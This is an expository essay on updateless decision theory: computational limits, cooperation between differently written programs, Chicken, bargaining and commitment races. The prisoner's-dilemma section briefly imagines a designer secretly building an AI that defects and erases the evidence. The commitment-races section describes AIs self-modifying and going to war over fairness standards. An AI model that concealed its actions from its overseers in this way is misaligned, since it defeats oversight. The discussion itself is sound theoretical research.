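UDT 1.1 needs far more computation than UDT 1.0. With *m* possible outputs and *n* possible inputs, there are *mⁿ* policies, because a policy assigns one of the *m* outputs to each input. Two outputs and two inputs give four policies, as in Dai's problem, while two outputs and ten inputs give 1,024. An agent using UDT 1.0 compares only two outputs in either case.

Because an input includes the agent's memories, the number of inputs also grows quickly. Suppose an agent chooses one of two acts at the start of each day and then sees one of two signals. Over ten days it could face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 histories, so it has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, a number with 308 digits. The agent's prior also has to describe how the world would respond to each policy, since a predictor might react to any part of it.

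In March and April 2024, the LessWrong user Diffractor tried to find a version of UDT that a limited agent could run. In the introduction to the sequence, *UDT1.01*, Diffractor describes bringing UDT to "a more computationally bounded setting" and promises an algorithm in the eighth post. The approach stays close to UDT 1.0. The agent considers its own action in the present situation and gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy.

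Diffractor first limited the worlds the agent has to consider to those in which making an action more likely in one situation changes the probability of any later observation by an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's policy elsewhere. The agent can then keep a separate number for the influence of each situation on each other one. The ten-day example needs millions of these numbers.

This does not fully separate the agent's choices, because utility can still depend on how they combine. Diffractor's example is a choice between a safe reward of 0.5 and a fight with a monster. The agent gets 1 for catching the monster unprepared and 0 otherwise, and the monster is prepared with the same probability *p* with which the agent chooses to fight. The policy is worth

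0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

The best *p* is 1/4, which gives a value of 9/16. As in the driver's problem, the value of acting one way depends on how likely the agent is to act that way in general.

Diffractor proposed that the agent estimate its current policy, work out which action would improve the result if made slightly more likely, and take that action. If the agent thinks it fights less than a quarter of the time, it fights, and if it thinks it fights more often, it plays safe. It should end up fighting about a quarter of the time if its beliefs about itself are accurate. This method moves toward a policy that no small change can improve, but that policy may not be the best one. In the $10 or $20 game, an agent that starts out expecting to choose $10 more than two thirds of the time will keep choosing it, just as under UDT 1.0.

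The fourth post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, further reduces the number of figures the agent must record. An agent may know that keeping secrets is generally useful without knowing exactly which situations benefit. So it can record how an action in each future situation affects its present expected utility, and leave out the effects on every other situation. With |A| actions, |O| possible observations and *n* steps, the number of figures falls from about |A| × |O|²ⁿ to about |A| × |O|ⁿ. In the ten-day example, it falls from about two million to about two thousand, but it still doubles with each extra day. Diffractor thought that grouping similar situations could make the number manageable, but did not know a principled way to group them.

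According to the post, an agent that has learned something since it started should use its present beliefs for ordinary effects on the future. For effects on a branch that it now knows did not happen, it should use the beliefs it held just before it learned which branch would occur. In counterfactual mugging, those are its beliefs just before it learned how the coin landed, so the heads branch still counts.

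That earlier self cannot have prepared an answer for every situation. In the fifth post, *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, Diffractor therefore tries to construct beliefs that a later self can consult as needed. Diffractor starts with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. In the original design, the price of one statement can depend on the prices of all the others, so the agent must compute all of them to find any one. Diffractor lets a bet on a statement depend only on the prices of statements of the same length or shorter, so that finding any one price takes a finite calculation.

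The earlier self may also think briefly about each question, for a time proportional to the question's length. This affects how updateless the agent is about mathematics. If Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π, the agent has no time to compute the digit, so it remains uncertain and probably pays. If Omega instead uses whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent sees the answer almost immediately and refuses to pay.

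The new inductor still did not work with the decision algorithm. Diffractor reported getting "lost in swamps of fiddly technical details" and encouraged someone else to continue. LessWrong's list of posts about UDT extends into 2026 but includes only the first five of the ten planned parts, so the promised algorithm is not among them. Other work on UDT has continued. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results about when agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time, and applies them to several versions of UDT. Those results concern whether an agent would preserve its way of making decisions, which is a separate problem from finding a good policy without checking every policy.

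## The prisoner's dilemma between differently written programs

The best policy may be impractical to compute, but "best" at least has a clear meaning for one agent, or for several that share a utility function. The meaning is much less clear when two people write programs with different goals. Dai raised this problem in the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, soon after publishing UDT 1.0. Omega asks two experts on these decision theories to design one AI each. Each AI first faces some problems alone, such as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, and then the two play a single prisoner's dilemma against each other without seeing each other's source code. Each designer's utility is the total score of their own AI.

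Dai assumed that two people playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in person would rationally defect. If so, they should also want their AIs to defect, because the AIs only carry out their designers' strategies. Yet an AI that uses TDT or UDT, and knows that its opponent does too, seems likely to cooperate, as it would with an exact copy. Dai thought a TDT program could defect only if it believed that the other AI used a different theory, which is false here, or that the two decisions were independent even though both AIs used TDT, which he did not see how to justify. The designers could add an exception that makes the AI defect, but a good decision theory shouldn't need one.

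### Whether the designers' choices are linked

Yudkowsky replied that a TDT agent should cooperate only if doing so makes it sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs, that the other program cooperates, even when that program also uses TDT. If a designer has a good reason to make an AI defect, a plain TDT program should find the same reason and defect without needing a special exception.

Yudkowsky also denied that the designers' choices were independent. Dai had applied the same reasoning to both players and concluded that both would defect, so he was already guessing the output of code he had never seen. Yudkowsky imagined watching AIs from distant civilizations meet. If the first three meetings ended in mutual cooperation, we would expect the same from the fourth, even though the civilizations had never been in contact.

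Dai answered with the example of a designer whose brain lesion makes him defect but doesn't affect his ability to build AIs. If everyone else builds cooperators, he will "take everyone else's lunch money". Dai also imagined pretending to agree with Yudkowsky, building an AI that defects, and having the AI erase the memory of it so that no evidence remains. Yudkowsky accepted that a rare and unpredictable defector would win. But if enough designers did this, TDT programs would expect it and defect against one another too.

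The example of the distant civilizations supports less than Yudkowsky needed. After three cases of mutual cooperation, I might expect the next AI to cooperate *whatever mine does*, in which case my AI should defect. My AI's choice should depend on how much the other program's move would vary with its own.

### How much correlation is enough

Let *q* be the probability that the other program makes the same move as mine, and suppose it is the same whichever move I make. With the payoffs given earlier (3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector), the expected values are:

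Cooperate: 2*q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = 2*q*

Defect: 1 × *q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q*

Cooperating is better when *q* is above 3/4. At 80%, the value of cooperating is 1.6 and the value of defecting is 1.4. At 70%, cooperating is worth 1.4 and defecting 1.6.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If we call them T, R, P and S, from highest to lowest, cooperating is better when

*q* > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

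The threshold is 60% with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, which Dai used in another example. Yudkowsky and Soares's version has the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, so its threshold is 50.05%, the same as for the predictor's accuracy in that problem.

The probability that the other program matches my move may depend on which move I make. Let *c* be the probability that it cooperates if I cooperate, and *d* the probability that it cooperates if I defect. Cooperating is worth 2*c* and defecting is worth 3*d* + (1 − *d*) = 1 + 2*d*, so I should cooperate only if *c* − *d* is more than 1/2. A program that cooperates 90% of the time regardless of what I do will usually match my cooperation, but *c* − *d* is zero, so I should defect. Cooperating with it is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 2.8.

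UDT leaves these probabilities to the mathematical intuition module. Since the code is hidden, the module must assign a probability to each program the other designer might have written and estimate how that program's output depends on S's. Dai thought in 2009 that representing the correlation between two agents was even harder than assigning a probability to a mathematical statement, unless the agents were identical or easy to prove equivalent. Logical inductors now assign probabilities to mathematical statements, but estimating *c* and *d* also requires judging what would follow if S returned something it does not return. Two UDT programs whose modules estimate *q* at 0.7 and 0.8 will make different moves, and the theory does not determine which estimate is wrong.

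The fraction of designers who use UDT may be too high an estimate of the correlation. Suppose a fraction *g* of possible opponents always make the same move as my program, and the rest act independently of it. Then *c* − *d* equals *g*, so my program should cooperate if *g* is above 1/2, however often the others cooperate. But a UDT program that puts *g* below 1/2 will defect, so *g* may be smaller than the fraction of opponents who use UDT. Such defections also make cooperating less attractive for programs with higher estimates. Dai therefore thought the agents needed some common knowledge of the probabilities and payoffs. Nesov doubted that even two agents who knew they were both using TDT would always cooperate, because one algorithm can return different outputs in different states of knowledge.

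A program might also reason that its own group is small, so defecting hardly changes what a random opponent will do. Yudkowsky noticed that this reasoning is unstable, because all the small groups that follow it form one large group whose choices are correlated.

It is also uncertain how many AIs would use such a theory. Dai considered an AI that responds to every input as its creator would have wanted under the creator's own decision theory. If the creator uses CDT, the AI takes only one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor examines it after its creation. But it defects in the hidden-code dilemma, because the creator's choice of design can't affect an opponent that never sees the code. Yudkowsky agreed that a pure CDT agent would not turn itself into a pure TDT agent.

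Dai inferred that a TDT program that meets an AI of alien origin will probably defect. It would have to estimate what fraction of the universe's AI designers use TDT, and Dai saw no reason for evolution to produce many such designers. Yudkowsky was more hopeful, since people are not pure CDT agents and most feel some pull toward taking one box when the stakes are high. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists a further difficulty for human players, who can't read their own source code. A UDT agent can, so its correlation with another program is at least a well-defined mathematical problem.

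### When one program can simulate the other

Knowing more about the opponent doesn't necessarily help. Soon after the hidden-code puzzle, Dai described a prisoner's dilemma between two UDT agents with very different amounts of computing power. In the version reproduced in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, agent A must decide within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation, while agent B has enough steps to run A from beginning to end.

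Suppose that B at first thinks A will match its move with a probability of 0.9, so that cooperating looks better. While working out the consequences of each move, B's module simulates A and finds out what A returns. There is now nothing left to be uncertain about:

| What B finds | Value to B of cooperating | Value to B of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 | 3 |
| **A defects** | 0 | 1 |

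B defects in both cases. A can't simulate B, but it can follow this argument and conclude that B will defect whatever A does. So A defects too, and each gets 1 instead of 2.

UDT was supposed to prevent agents from harming themselves in this way by updating. If B only saw A's move, it could keep considering the worlds in which A moved differently, just as it keeps considering the other side of Omega's coin. But here B learns A's move by calculation, and although UDT 1.0 does not update on its input X, its module can still become certain about mathematics.

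Nesov asked why B would provoke mutual defection, and suggested that A's move might depend on B's, so that B could not simply calculate it. Dai replied that B could keep running A until A ran out of time and had to return something. B also does not choose whether to run the simulation, because it chooses its output only after the module has finished. Programming the module never to simulate opponents would be a poor remedy, since knowing the other player's move is a great advantage in rock-paper-scissors.

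Gary Drescher found the same trouble in a problem with one player, which became known as "agent simulates predictor". In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, rather than simulating the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor, so it works out whether box B is full and treats this as settled. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more either way, so the agent takes both. The predictor foresees this reasoning and leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent that always took only box B would get $1 million.

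In a formal version based on Slepnev's work, computing power seems to be only part of the problem. The predictor and the agent both search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and the other uses set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is reliable. If the predictor uses arithmetic and the agent uses set theory with a limit on the length of proofs, the agent can prove that box B is full exactly when it takes one box, so it takes one box and gets the million. If they swap methods, the agent can search for longer proofs but can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is reliable, so it takes both boxes. Arguably, an agent with no grounds for trusting the prediction should take both boxes, but the predictor is still right about it, and the agent gets only $1,000.

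In April 2010, Dai described two further cases in which the time an agent takes matters as much as its answer. In one, Omega simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation has chosen one box by then. The real agent has 10²⁰⁰ free steps, but if it uses too many of them, it loses the million even if it eventually takes one box. In the other, Omega shows the agent a million boxes and puts $1 million in every box except the one it predicts the agent will choose. Omega has 10¹⁰⁰ steps for its prediction, plus any shortcuts it can find, and the agent has slightly more steps, which it wants to use to be hard to predict. UDT 1.0 does badly in both cases because it compares outputs without choosing how to compute them.

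### Choosing which program to become

In January 2011 Dai proposed UDT2 to deal with these problems. A UDT2 agent chooses which program to become and how long to think before becoming it. The mathematical intuition module runs continuously. At intervals, the agent interrupts it and queries it about what would follow from statements of the form "S, on input X, becomes program T at time *t*". The agent then becomes the program T with the highest expected utility. One option is always to keep thinking and query the module again later.

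In the dilemma between A and B, Dai thought A should become a program K, which does the following:

1. It simulates the original A and the original B.
2. It cooperates if both of them turn into K within a certain time.
3. Otherwise it defects.

B may still simulate A, but now it only finds out that A becomes K. A's move is still undetermined, because K's move depends on whether B also becomes K. If B does, both cooperate and B gets 2; otherwise K defects and B gets at most 1. So B becomes K too, and its extra computing power does no harm.

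Dai believed that UDT2 also solved Drescher's problem and the two cases from 2010. It may solve the problem of the copies that have to choose different options, too. If each copy's module predicts that the other will rewrite itself in the same way, both will become the program "return A on input 1, and otherwise return B", even without a rule to ignore their input until the end.

But Dai had not formulated UDT2 precisely, and said when he reposted the proposal that he was not very happy with it. The solution also works only if A and B settle on the same K. Suppose B's designer has thought of a slightly different program, K′, which cooperates only with agents that become K′. If A becomes K and B becomes K′, both defect. B could avoid mutual defection by simulating A and adopting K, but A has to decide without being able to check that B will adopt K. A therefore still needs a module that can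 work out how a differently written agent would respond.

### A few defectors among many cooperators

The man with the brain lesion was a single exception. To see what happens when there are more, suppose that 90% of a large population uses UDT and 10% uses CDT. Nobody can recognize the CDT agents. Pairs chosen at random play one prisoner's dilemma, and all the UDT agents make the same choice. If they cooperate, the average payoffs are:

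UDT agents: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

CDT agents: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8

The UDT agents are right to cooperate in their situation, since they would average only 1 if they all defected. A single UDT agent can't get 2.8 by defecting, because the others make the same choice. Yet with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the CDT agents average exactly 1 more than the UDT agents, whatever the fraction of UDT agents, as long as the UDT agents cooperate.

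Dai first described the case in August 2009 with three players. Omega has built two TDT programs with different goals and asks you to design a third player. Omega then picks two of the three for a game in which each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. The TDT programs can read your program's code but can't tell which opponent they face, so each has an even chance of facing the other. If you submit a CDT program, which defects, a TDT program's expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. It therefore cooperates, and your program gets 6. If you submit a TDT program, everyone cooperates and yours gets 5. You should therefore submit the CDT program even if you use TDT yourself.

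Yudkowsky suggested that the TDT programs might instead always defect if you submit a CDT program, which would give you a reason to submit a cooperator. This could deter a designer who anticipates their response, but another participant pointed out that CDT agents could still arise through evolution or chance. Suppose Bob is born into a population of TDT agents, and a random mutation makes him use CDT. If nobody can tell, Bob will do better than his neighbors, and if success leads to more children, there will be more agents like him in the next generation.

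In the population above, this would continue until only half the agents used UDT. At that point cooperating is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 to a UDT agent, the same as mutual defection. Below one half, UDT agents who know the proportion defect, and everyone gets 1. If defectors can use their winnings to gain power over others, UDT agents may have to stop cooperating much earlier. Dai thought that in the extreme case the proportion of cooperators would have to be close to 100% for UDT agents to keep cooperating, since even one defector might eventually acquire all of a group's resources.

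This result does not show that a UDT agent in the population chooses wrongly. If agents could recognize one another, UDT agents would defect against CDT agents and average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, while the CDT agents would get 1. The CDT agents' average of 2.8 therefore depends on others mistaking them for something else. But the case does undermine a common argument for UDT, that its users end up richer. Causal theorists say that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are richer only because they receive better opportunities, and a defender of UDT has to say much the same about the CDT agents here. The case also shows that no decision theory does best in every population, and that a designer whose choice is independent of everyone else's has a reason to build a defector. Dai still lists the case among the open problems.

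### Cooperation by proof

If the programs can read each other's code, they can cooperate without anyone estimating a correlation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) presents this as a game of choosing which program to submit. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs, each with access to the other's code, such that neither player would gain by submitting a different program. One example is two copies of a program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. A player who submits anything else gets 1 instead of 2. But adding a comment to one copy makes both defect, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs.

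Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted programs that could recognize cooperators written in other ways. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. If two programs tried to simulate each other instead, neither would finish, because each would be simulating the other simulating it.

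When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Slepnev proved that they cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. The proof goes as follows:

1. If A is provable, then B is true, because the second FairBot cooperates on finding such a proof. Likewise, if B is provable, then A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, each part is provable separately.
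3. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, it follows that "A and B" is provable.

Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem, which led an agent to the worse option in the problem of the $5 and $10 bills, here leads both agents to the better one. The argument relies on what the programs do, so they can be written in different programming languages and even use different systems of axioms, within limits. If the axioms prove only truths, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

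FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, where it could have had 3. PrudentBot corrects this by adding a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it *and* that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. For the second proof, PrudentBot uses Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because no proof of that program's cooperation exists, and arithmetic can't establish this without assuming its own consistency. The first program's payoffs are:

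| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

These results hold for programs that can search through all proofs. Barasz and colleagues explain that a version limited to proofs up to a certain length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

This is the most precise account of cooperation between differently written programs, but it avoids the central difficulty in Dai's puzzle. If the code is hidden, FairBot can prove nothing about its opponent, so it defects. FairBot and PrudentBot also follow fixed rules that their designers chose for this game. They do not weigh the consequences of their outputs as a UDT agent does, and they do not use evidence that the opponent will *probably* cooperate. There is also no obvious best program for UDT to select. Barasz and colleagues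 tried several definitions of optimality for such programs and found obstacles to each.

### Programs that see how similar they are

In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues proposed an arrangement in which programs need to know much less about each other. Each player submits a policy, and each policy receives a number that indicates how different the two are before it acts. The number might come from a mediator who wants to enable cooperation, or the players might see that the same code base generated both policies. Games like the prisoner's dilemma then have equilibria in which both players submit policies that cooperate if the reported difference is small enough.

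To see why this can be stable, suppose that two policies following this rule always receive a low enough number. A player who switches to a policy that always defects will get 3 if the reported difference still looks small, and 1 otherwise. If the probability of escaping notice is *e*, switching is worth

3*e* + (1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*

This is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if *e* is below 1/2, so the measure of similarity can be quite unreliable as long as it detects defectors more than half the time.

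The players don't have to believe that their choices are logically correlated. Each can reason causally that submitting a different policy will change the number the opponent sees. This makes the theory easier to apply than UDT, but someone must supply a trustworthy number. A UDT agent would have to calculate it from what it knows about the two programs, and would need to know whether they are similar in ways that affect *this* decision. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a player whose opponent always defects can do no better than defect.

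### Similarity as shared information

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, try to derive similarity from an agent's own beliefs. Their embedded agents consider hypotheses about whole universes, including themselves and any other agents, so each agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. Its action can then be evidence about what a similar agent will do, and because it chooses by EDT, it cooperates with an exact copy.

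The agent's prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and each additional bit halves the weight, as in UDASSA. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe each of two policies separately, but only 200 bits to describe the second once the first is known. Describing both then takes 1,200 bits instead of 2,000, so the policies share 800 bits of information. A universe with two similar agents therefore starts with far more weight than an otherwise equally simple one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under such a prior, an agent's policy always shares some information with its environment. They expect similarity to arise when agents have a common origin, such as the same base model, or independently arrive at similar solutions to a task.

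They also define an alternative to Nash equilibrium called a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. Agents of this kind eventually come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if they give the true universe some probability from the start. This condition is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains the agents themselves and their beliefs about one another. Idealized agents can satisfy it by using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs which can consult the same device, but no ordinary computer could run these agents.

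Of the three approaches, this one comes closest to providing the *q* that UDT lacks, since it requires neither visible code nor an external measure of similarity. But sharing *some* information is a much weaker condition than matching each other's move more than three quarters of the time. Two programs might have nearly all their code in common and differ only in the line that decides whether to cooperate. The convergence result also applies to agents that learn over a long period, whereas Dai's programs meet once and have no record of each other's play, so their estimate of *q* would come almost entirely from the prior. The agents in this approach also update on what they observe, so one that learned that Omega's coin had landed tails would presumably keep its $100. The theory would still need to combine its treatment of similarity with UDT's method of choosing without updating.

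## Chicken and dividing ten dollars: when both players are updateless

In the prisoner's dilemma, two UDT agents at least agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. In the game of Chicken, each player's favorite outcome is the one in which the other gives way. Two drivers head toward each other, and each either dares (keeps going straight) or swerves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

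| | Other dares | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The best reply to a driver who dares is to swerve, and the best reply to one who swerves is to dare. So there are two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves. In a third, both choose at random. If the other driver dares with probability *p*, the values are:

Dare: −9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 14*p*

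Swerve: *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*

These are equal when *p* is 1/6. If both drivers dare with that probability, each averages about 2.67, and they crash once in 36 games.

Suppose a UDT agent plays against a CDT agent that knows its policy, perhaps from reading its code. If the UDT agent's policy is to dare, the CDT agent swerves and the UDT agent gets 5. If its policy is to swerve, the CDT agent dares and the UDT agent gets 1. The UDT agent therefore dares.

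If two UDT agents both reason this way, each expects its own firmness to make the other swerve, so both dare and each gets −9. Exact copies avoid the crash because they compare 3 for both swerving with −9 for both daring, and swerve. More generally, let *q* again be the probability that the other player makes the same move as I do. Daring is then worth 5 − 14*q* and swerving 1 + 2*q*, so swerving is better if *q* is above 1/4. The value of *q* is 1 for a copy and 0 for an opponent that reads my policy and replies to it. UDT does not specify *q* for an opponent that is a different updateless program.

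### Who decides first

Abram Demski described this as a matter of order in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). A UDT agent decides "before" an updating agent but "at the same time" as another UDT agent. These terms refer to logical time, the order in which one piece of reasoning depends on another, which need not match clock time. Macé, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that studies conflict between AI systems, makes a similar point using the Stackelberg game from economics, in which a leader chooses first and a follower sees the choice and makes the best reply. A perfect predictor is a follower because, although she fills the box in Newcomb's problem before you choose, she is replying to your choice.

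The CDT agent in Chicken is a follower too, since it takes the UDT agent's policy as given. When two UDT agents meet, both try to lead. Demski compares them to people who write down their decisions simultaneously. Agents with other decision theories may also have to choose simultaneously, but they can use past experience to guess each other's moves. Demski thinks UDT agents can't. This is slightly too strong, because a UDT policy can prescribe different moves after different experiences, but the agent has to choose that policy from its prior, before it has learned how other agents choose theirs.

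Leading also makes the decision harder, because a policy covers every situation and so takes more thought to choose than a single act. Yet an agent that wants others to respond to its policy has to settle on it early and make it simple enough for them to predict. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision."

UDT 1.1 can coordinate the instances of one agent because they share a prior and so find the same best policy, but agents from different designers may have different priors. Most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium have them learn it over many real or imagined rounds. However, repeating a game usually creates a vast number of new equilibria, as results called folk theorems show, and some are bad for everyone. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, warn that if each player aims for an equilibrium slightly better for itself,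 the resulting combination of strategies may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

### Dividing ten dollars

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game that Slepnev described in 2011, in which there are many more ways to disagree. Two players each write down a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. If the total is $10 or less, each gets the amount they wrote. If it is more, neither gets anything. The game has these equilibria:

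- The players' numbers add up to exactly 10. There are eleven such pairs, from 0 and 10 to 10 and 0.
- Both players write 10. Neither gets anything, but neither can gain by changing their number alone.
- The players randomize. For example, each writes 4 with probability 2/3 and 6 with probability 1/3. Writing 4 always pays $4, and writing 6 pays 2/3 × $6 = $4 on average. In one game out of nine, both write 6 and get nothing. Other pairs of numbers give similar equilibria.

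For a UDT agent, the value of writing *x* is *x* multiplied by the probability that the other player writes at most 10 − *x*, supposing that the agent writes *x*. What it should write depends entirely on that probability:

| What the agent believes about the other player | What it writes |
|---|---|
| **An exact copy** | 5 |
| **Makes the best reply to whatever the agent writes** | 9 |
| **Writes 9 in any case** | 1 |
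| **Equally likely to write any number, independently** | 5 or 6 |

If each of two UDT agents believes that the other will make the best reply, both write 9 and get nothing. UDT therefore doesn't select an equilibrium. Each agent's mathematical intuition module has to supply its belief about the other, and the two modules can supply incompatible beliefs. Choosing a whole policy doesn't help, because the players receive no differing inputs, so a policy is just a number.

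### How a better predictor ends up with one dollar

Soares and Fallenstein use the game to criticize proof-based UDT, the version that searches for proofs of what its choices lead to. A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't know the details of UDT but has heard that it predicts well. The human expects the agent to foresee a 9 and respond with 1, and so writes 9. The agent's ability to predict the human makes it the follower. It simulates the human writing 9, finds that it can get $1 by writing 1 and nothing by writing more, and writes 1.

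One reply is that the human wrote 9 only because they expected the agent to give in. Suppose the agent's policy were to write 5 even when it foresees a 9. A human who understood this would write 5 too. If a fraction *s* of opponents would write 5 in response to this policy and the rest would write 9 regardless, refusing to give in earns the agent 5*s* dollars on average, while giving in earns $1. Refusing is therefore better if *s* is above 1/5.

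It seems that an updateless agent ought to reason this way, but proof-based UDT doesn't. Once it can prove that the human writes 9, it can also prove that it will get nothing if it writes 5. Its calculation leaves out the possibility that a refusal would have changed the human's mind. The better reasoning is much harder to write as an algorithm than to describe in words.

Refusing every time also leaves you with nothing when the other player won't lower their demand. Yudkowsky has suggested giving in some of the time. If you think $5 is fair and the other player demands a larger amount *d*, you give in with probability slightly below 5/*d*. A demand for $9 then succeeds just under 5/9 of the time and earns less than $5 on average, so nobody gains by making it. Against someone who would have demanded $9 anyway, you average about 56 cents instead of nothing. Dai did not know how to generalize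 this into a decision theory. The method also depends on an idea of what is fair, and the two players may disagree about that.

### Commitment races

A driver can win at Chicken by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window before the other driver does. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control what the others do.

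The agent that commits "first" is the one whose commitment the other responds to, regardless of clock time. Suppose agent B works out at nine o'clock that agent A will commit to daring at noon, and B therefore decides to swerve. A wins the race, even though it commits three hours later, because B's decision was a response to A's. Each agent thus gains by committing before it has thought about the other, since it can't give way to a commitment it doesn't know about. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a bunch of commitments all at once. Agents would do better collectively if they all learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit early.

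The result can be disastrous if both sides commit without knowing about each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different standards of fairness. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

The two standards can conflict, for example when Ann and Bob are dividing $10 and Bob has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could have received. Ann's maximum is $10 and Bob's is $5, so Ann gets $6.67 and Bob gets $3.33. If Ann has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob to the Nash solution, their demands add up to $11.67, and each can sincerely regard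 the other as the bully.

A LessWrong post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that agents have no need to hurry. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it doesn't simulate the other side until it has committed. Because demands may still overlap, the post proposes a graded punishment. Suppose both sides commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If *x* is the share each ends up with, then

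*x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*)

and so *x* is 47. For an equal demand of *d* percent on each side, the same rule leaves each with 200 − 3*d*. They get 35% each if both demand 55%, and nothing if both demand two thirds. A small misjudgment is therefore cheap, but a large one is still ruinous.

Within days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that had made itself immovable without knowing about the exception. The exception seems harmless, because it could not have encouraged those opponents to become immovable. But if agents add it, becoming immovable is a winning strategy again. A commenter argued that refusing to yield punishes the earlier decision to become immovable, so it is worthwhile even when the opponent can no longer change its mind. This works only if whoever made that decision could at least roughly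 anticipate the refusal.

In a similar discussion under Demski's post, one participant thought UDT should crash into a "madman" who used to be smart, because a smart opponent that foresaw the crash would not have become a madman. Dai asked whether the participant would swerve against a UDT agent with vastly more computing power. Dai would not swerve, reasoning that the agent would simulate Dai's choice and adapt to it.

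### Ignoring logical facts as well

A UDT agent's module may still prove that an opponent will dare. The natural remedy is logical updatelessness, which means the agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it had before doing the mathematics.

In Chicken, suppose those early beliefs give a probability *r* that the opponent will reply to my policy, and 1 − *r* that it will dare whatever I do. A policy of always daring is worth 5*r* − 9(1 − *r*) = 14*r* − 9. A policy of swerving when I can prove that the opponent will dare is worth 1, because both kinds of opponent will then dare. Always daring is better if *r* is above 5/7. But if the opponent is the same kind of agent and makes the same estimate about me, it also dares, and we crash. To estimate *r*, I need to know how the opponent estimates its own *r*, which depends on what it thinks about me. Logical updatelessness helps an agent against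 opponents that reply to its policy, but it doesn't determine which agent should swerve when both try to commit first.

It is also unclear when the early beliefs should stop developing. An agent that thinks for too long finds out what its opponent will do, while one that stops too soon hardly understands the game. Demski noted that logical inductors guarantee almost nothing about the quality of their early beliefs. An agent that ignored all mathematics could not work out the consequences of any policy. Demski concluded that ignoring observations still seems worthwhile but ignoring logic does not, though he was uncomfortable with treating the two so differently.

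### Blackmail

In his 2013 criticism of UDT, Yudkowsky also claimed that a UDT agent can be blackmailed. He thought the agent would treat the blackmailer's strategy as fixed and fail to realize that the blackmailer is acting only because a simulation showed that the agent would pay. The reply on LessWrong was that a UDT agent chooses how to respond to blackmail without first assuming that it has been blackmailed, so it chooses to refuse, and nobody blackmails it.

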